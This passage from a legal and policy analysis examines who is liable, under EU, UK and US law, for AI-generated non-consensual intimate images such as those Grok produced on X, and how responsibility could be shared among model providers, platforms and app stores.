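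Almost any capable image generator could produce such a picture occasionally, so the regulation limits when a provider is at fault. A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to make this material, as a nudifier is. A provider of a general-purpose system breaks it if two conditions are met. First, the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Second, the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct observed or reported misuse.

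This wording favours neither product design nor refusals. An edit button under a stranger's photo is a user-facing functionality, while a model's tendency to undress people in images results from training. The preamble's examples of safeguards are mostly guardrails, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and classifying outputs. The preamble also lists restrictions on use, detection of abuse and ways to report it.

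The regulation sets no maximum failure rate. OpenAI's newest image models let through about 0.5% to 1% of deliberately difficult sexual prompts, and a regulator would have to decide whether that counts as reliable prevention. However, the preamble says safeguards should match the state of the art, which makes rivals' products a benchmark. If ChatGPT and Gemini decline requests that Grok carries out, as they did in the Reuters tests, xAI would struggle to argue that its safeguards are adequate.

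The ban's main weakness is its definition of intimate parts. The preamble lists the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. It leaves out realistic pictures of partly dressed people in which none of these shows, so most bikini edits are outside the ban. Fewer than half of the NSII conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed on X included a request to remove clothing or expose more skin, and many of the pictures from those requests may not have shown anything on the list. Even perfect enforcement could therefore leave more than half of that abuse untouched.

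EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, says in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban and used the wrong process, since the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. While the text was still under negotiation, the digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch called in its *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) for a clear division of liability. It wanted providers and deployers who had proper safeguards in place, including those who release open-source systems, not to be liable for other people's misuse.

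The final text partly does this, because what counts as a reasonable fix depends on the system and how its provider released it. But because the rules were rushed, companies had to comply before they knew how the regulator would finally interpret them. The Commission published only draft guidelines on the day the ban began to apply, and it is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

### Deployers and their supervisors

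The ban is much narrower for deployers. A deployer violates it only by using a system to make the prohibited material. Deployers may use a badly protected system for lawful purposes, and accidental outputs do not violate the ban.

Suppose a social network licenses another company's image editor and puts it under every photo, knowing that the editor's guardrails are weak. If the network offers the editor under its own name, the AI Act gives it the duties of a provider. If the editor keeps the supplier's name, the network may be only a deployer, and the ban would not require it to remove the editor. The DSA might require that, but its duty to assess risks applies only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

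The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Most people who ask for these pictures are therefore not deployers, and criminal law has to deal with them.

The European Commission's AI Office is in charge when one corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as with Grok's own website and app. National authorities supervise most other systems, including a nudifier built on a downloaded model. According to the European Union's regulation, member states were late in setting up parts of this supervisory framework, so the regulators overseeing the least scrupulous services may also be the least prepared.

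Penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. People can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court. This is an improvement for victims, who in AI Forensics' view had no clear path to a remedy in January. The ban took effect too late to cover the pictures Grok made in the winter of 2025–26.

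xAI also has a softer commitment. It signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, and so agreed to identify risks that include NSII and child sexual abuse material. AI Forensics wanted the AI Office to investigate whether xAI had kept to this.

The office began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Rules requiring labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-made content took effect the same day. A mark can help investigators trace a picture to its generator, but it does little to help a woman whose followers have just watched Grok make the picture.

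### Privacy law and a British MP's claim

Privacy law covers many pictures that the nudification ban leaves out. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a company's use of identifiable people's data, including photographs, regardless of which parts of the body they show. An edit that puts someone in a bikini or removes a woman's hijab can violate it.

Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes the cases that followed the surge on X. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU privacy regulator for X, is examining whether the company had a lawful basis for processing people's data, assessed the impact beforehand, and built in data protection "by design and by default". Italy's regulator has said that making deepfakes requires both an ordinary legal basis and one of the special conditions for using sensitive data, such as explicit consent.

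The Irish inquiry could decide whether the law requires Grok's outputs to be private by default. Under the GDPR's rule on defaults, a company must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the individual does something to allow it. Grok publicly posted edited photos of women who had done nothing to publish the edits. X could reply that many of the women had made the original photos public, but that does not mean they agreed to publish the edited versions. If the regulator accepts this reasoning, X would have to change the default even for pictures that a nudity filter would allow.

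Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has opened a similar investigation. Jess Asato, a Labour MP, sued xAI in the High Court in June 2026 under the same area of law, alleging misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. X users had prompted Grok to make images of her after she criticised Musk and the chatbot. She says one video showed her being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault. In July she also asked the court to order xAI to adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" against manipulated images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

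Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the content possible, which places responsibility with the provider rather than the user. The order she wants would be awkward to carry out for one person, because xAI would have to check every upload for her face. Refusing such edits of all real people would be simpler and would also protect women who can't afford to sue.

### Section 230 and the lawsuits in the United States

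American law has no equivalent of the GDPR, and for decades Section 230 has protected online services from most claims about content that other people provide. DiResta and Szóka argue that it does not protect a company from claims about content the company develops even "in part", as xAI does when Grok generates an image. Section 230 also does not protect companies from federal criminal charges.

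xAI could answer that the user supplies the photo and the idea, and that Grok only carries out an instruction. This would be a reasonable defence for a tool that adjusts brightness. It is much weaker for one that has to invent the body under a woman's coat, because nothing the user supplied contains that part of the picture.

How much the states can do depends on whether Section 230 covers Grok's own images. If it does not, they can sue xAI for making them, as Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico have done. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, before sending xAI a cease-and-desist letter. Minnesota's nudification law, now on hold, would impose a direct duty on providers.

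Private plaintiffs include Ashley St. Clair, whose claim also concerns pictures of her as a minor; Amani Al-Khatahtbeh; and people in class actions over images of children. One complaint alleges that xAI failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails". Under that standard, as under the EU's reference to the state of the art, refusals by competitors' models become evidence against xAI.

The Federal Trade Commission could act under ordinary consumer law. DiResta and Szóka suggest it could accuse X and xAI of deceiving customers, since X claims "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and bans NSII. It could also call the practice unfair, as it did in a case against Aylo, the owner of Pornhub. Aylo settled and agreed to check, before publishing an uploaded video, that everyone in it was a consenting adult.

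A settlement sets no precedent, and DiResta and Szóka think judges should be wary of extending it to all social media. The government could violate constitutional limits on searches if it forced companies to scan everything users post. That objection seems much weaker for pictures made by X's own AI, because X could check Grok's output without searching anyone's private messages.

### What X owes as a platform

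In January 2026, the European Commission opened a DSA investigation into whether X properly assessed the risks before it released Grok's image features in Europe. Those risks include gender-based violence and harm to fundamental rights as well as illegal content, so the case can cover bikini edits that no criminal law forbids. Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) describes a study of X's three annual risk reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. None of the three mentions Grok. In one, X calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classes its spread as a "low risk item". After examining the legal and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should therefore have included it in the reports.

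X might say that its reports covered the subject in general terms, since AI Forensics found that they name generative AI as a significant source of risk. But *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that the Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million after finding that Temu's assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of the risks of its own service. A report that discusses generative AI but leaves out the platform's own chatbot seems to have much the same fault.

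The omission could also hinder enforcement of the AI Act. When an AI system is part of a very large platform, regulators are supposed to start with the platform's DSA risk assessment, but X's assessments contain nothing about Grok. Regulators can still investigate afterwards, but the regulation's preamble says they may use information a company provides under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Grok's logs might therefore prove a breach of the DSA but be unusable in a case about the nudification ban.

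AI Forensics also pointed out in January that the DSA applied to Grok on X but not to Grok's own website and apps, so pressure on X could push the worst material onto the website. The nudification ban now covers both, but only for nudity, so a bikini edit on Grok's website is still outside it. Unless the Commission accepts that the website is a related system of X, the DSA apparently doesn't cover such an edit either, which leaves only privacy law.

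Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not enforced the Digital Services Act (DSA). Her criticism is fair in the case of X, which the Commission had not decided more than ten months after opening it. But better enforcement of the DSA's risk duties would not have affected most nudifiers, which are too small for those duties to apply. The 181 sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found had a combined total of about 40 million monthly visitors worldwide, fewer than a single platform needs in the EU alone for the duties to apply.

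In Britain, Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. By 14 October it was deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. After X changed its systems, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of reports and complaints. That focus fits the Grok pictures, but the outcome then depends on which of them are illegal, and English law is unclear about pictures of people in swimwear.

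Britain's Online Safety Act places content duties on platforms and search services. A chatbot built into X is covered, but a standalone chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users share content may not be. The government said in early 2026 that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots and make it a crime to supply nudification tools.

The United States regulates the platform only after a picture exists. Under the Take It Down Act, X must remove a reported image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. DiResta and Szóka note that the act does not require Grok to stop anyone from uploading the same photo again for another edit. The law treats X the same whether a stranger uploaded the picture or X's own chatbot generated it.

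### App stores and search engines

The nudification ban does not mention app stores, so the Commission used the DSA. On the day the ban took effect, it sent formal questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they keep nudifiers from spreading through their services. It asked whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they do to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. These requests for information are not accusations, but an incomplete answer can itself lead to a fine.

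In the United States, app stores mostly enforce their own rules. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google in January to remove X and Grok under the stores' terms for developers, and had received no reply by the end of the month. In November, Senators Wyden, Markey and Luján questioned technology companies about nudifiers in app stores and advertising (Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps*, 2026). DiResta and Szóka suggest that the FTC might accuse Apple and Google of breaking a promise to customers if the companies say they require apps to moderate such content but don't.

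An app store should have less responsibility for Grok than for a nudifier. The store can tell what a nudifier is for from its description, and removing it barely affects honest users. To learn how well Grok's filters work, the store would need to test them, and removing Grok would affect everyone who uses it for other purposes. A proportionate step would be for the store to refuse further updates until the company disables the image tool.

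### Blocks and court orders elsewhere

Indonesia and Malaysia did not wait for an investigation and had blocked Grok by 12 January 2026, although Privacy International describes such blocks as temporary. X announced its limits on pictures of real people two or three days later. DiResta and Szóka credit foreign regulators and public anger for whatever concessions Musk made. The timing is consistent with that, but Ofcom and California acted in the same few days, so nobody can tell how much the blocks achieved alone.

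A country can block a service quickly, without first determining which layer failed. But a block also removes every harmless use, and it protects residents only from requests made inside the country. Just Security notes that under X's own country-by-country limits, someone in a permissive country can still make a picture of a person in a strict one, and that the picture can reach her home country within minutes. A Dutch court has ordered changes to Grok, which is a more targeted remedy because a service can keep operating while its owner fixes the fault.

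French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation on 2 January. Vergnolle cites a Le Monde report that they suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. If they could prove that, the case would be about deliberate conduct rather than inadequate safeguards, and whether X met the industry standard would hardly matter.

### When one company owns every layer

X's owner could have removed the edit button, tightened the filter, made the results private or deleted them sooner. The same management controlled all four, so asking which department was at fault makes little sense. The fairest rule is to judge such a company by how many abusive pictures reach people and let it choose how to reduce that number.

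In January, AI Forensics similarly asked the Commission to make clear that AI providers share responsibility with the large platforms they are embedded in. It argued that the company could not call the misuse unforeseeable, because plain requests were enough to get the pictures. It added that the platform put each result one click from more than 500 million users, and that xAI and X were already coordinating because they had a common owner.

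When separate laws cover platforms and AI models, a company that owns both can shift blame between its subsidiaries. It can tell the platform regulator that another subsidiary built the model, and tell the AI regulator that the platform is responsible for publication. The 2026 regulation reduces this problem by putting providers and deployers in the same corporate group under one supervisor, but the limit on reusing information between cases partly brings the problem back.

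A company that is penalized for every abusive picture it produces, but not for the harmless requests it blocks, will block too much. Regulators could limit this by requiring it to publish how often it does each. The user's guilt should not reduce the company's share of the responsibility. A man who asks for an abusive picture of his colleague has wronged her, but his request did not make it harder for X to refuse.

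### When separate firms hold the layers

Dividing responsibility between separate companies is harder because the effects of their failures multiply. In the earlier illustration, abusive images on X rose to 14.1 times their former level. A filter that stopped nine in ten would have prevented 12.7 of the 14.1, and limiting the tool to verified users would have prevented 11.0. Suppose one company ran the filter, another decided who could use the tool, and both failed. The amounts each could have prevented add up to 23.7, or 168% of the harm that occurred.

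A court therefore can't divide the damages by asking how much of the harm each company caused. In such cases, many legal systems let the victim recover the full amount from either company, which can then claim a contribution from the other. This suits victims of NSII, who have no way of knowing which layer failed. For this to be fair, a company should be liable only if it neglected something within its own control. That would also protect the careful open-source developers AlgorithmWatch was worried about.

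What each company controls depends on the product. If Perplexity's AI account on X began producing NSII, Perplexity would be responsible for the filters and what the account posted. X could not retrain Perplexity's model, but it would see the complaints first, and it could stop AI accounts from replying to strangers with pictures. It would be reasonable to hold X liable if it had seen a pattern of abuse and done nothing.

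The person who runs a nudifier site deserves most of the blame, since the site exists only to make fake nude images. The developer of the open-weight model it uses can take precautions before release but can't recall the copies afterwards. Hosts, payment companies and app stores usually learn what a customer is doing only when someone tells them, and their duty should start then.

The people who run nudifiers are often anonymous and abroad, while Apple, Google and Meta have offices and lawyers in Europe. Regulators will therefore keep turning to the companies they can find, as the Commission did on the ban's first day. That is sensible if it gets the apps removed, but a fine on an app store should reflect what the store failed to do, not make up for the penalty the nudifier's operator escaped.
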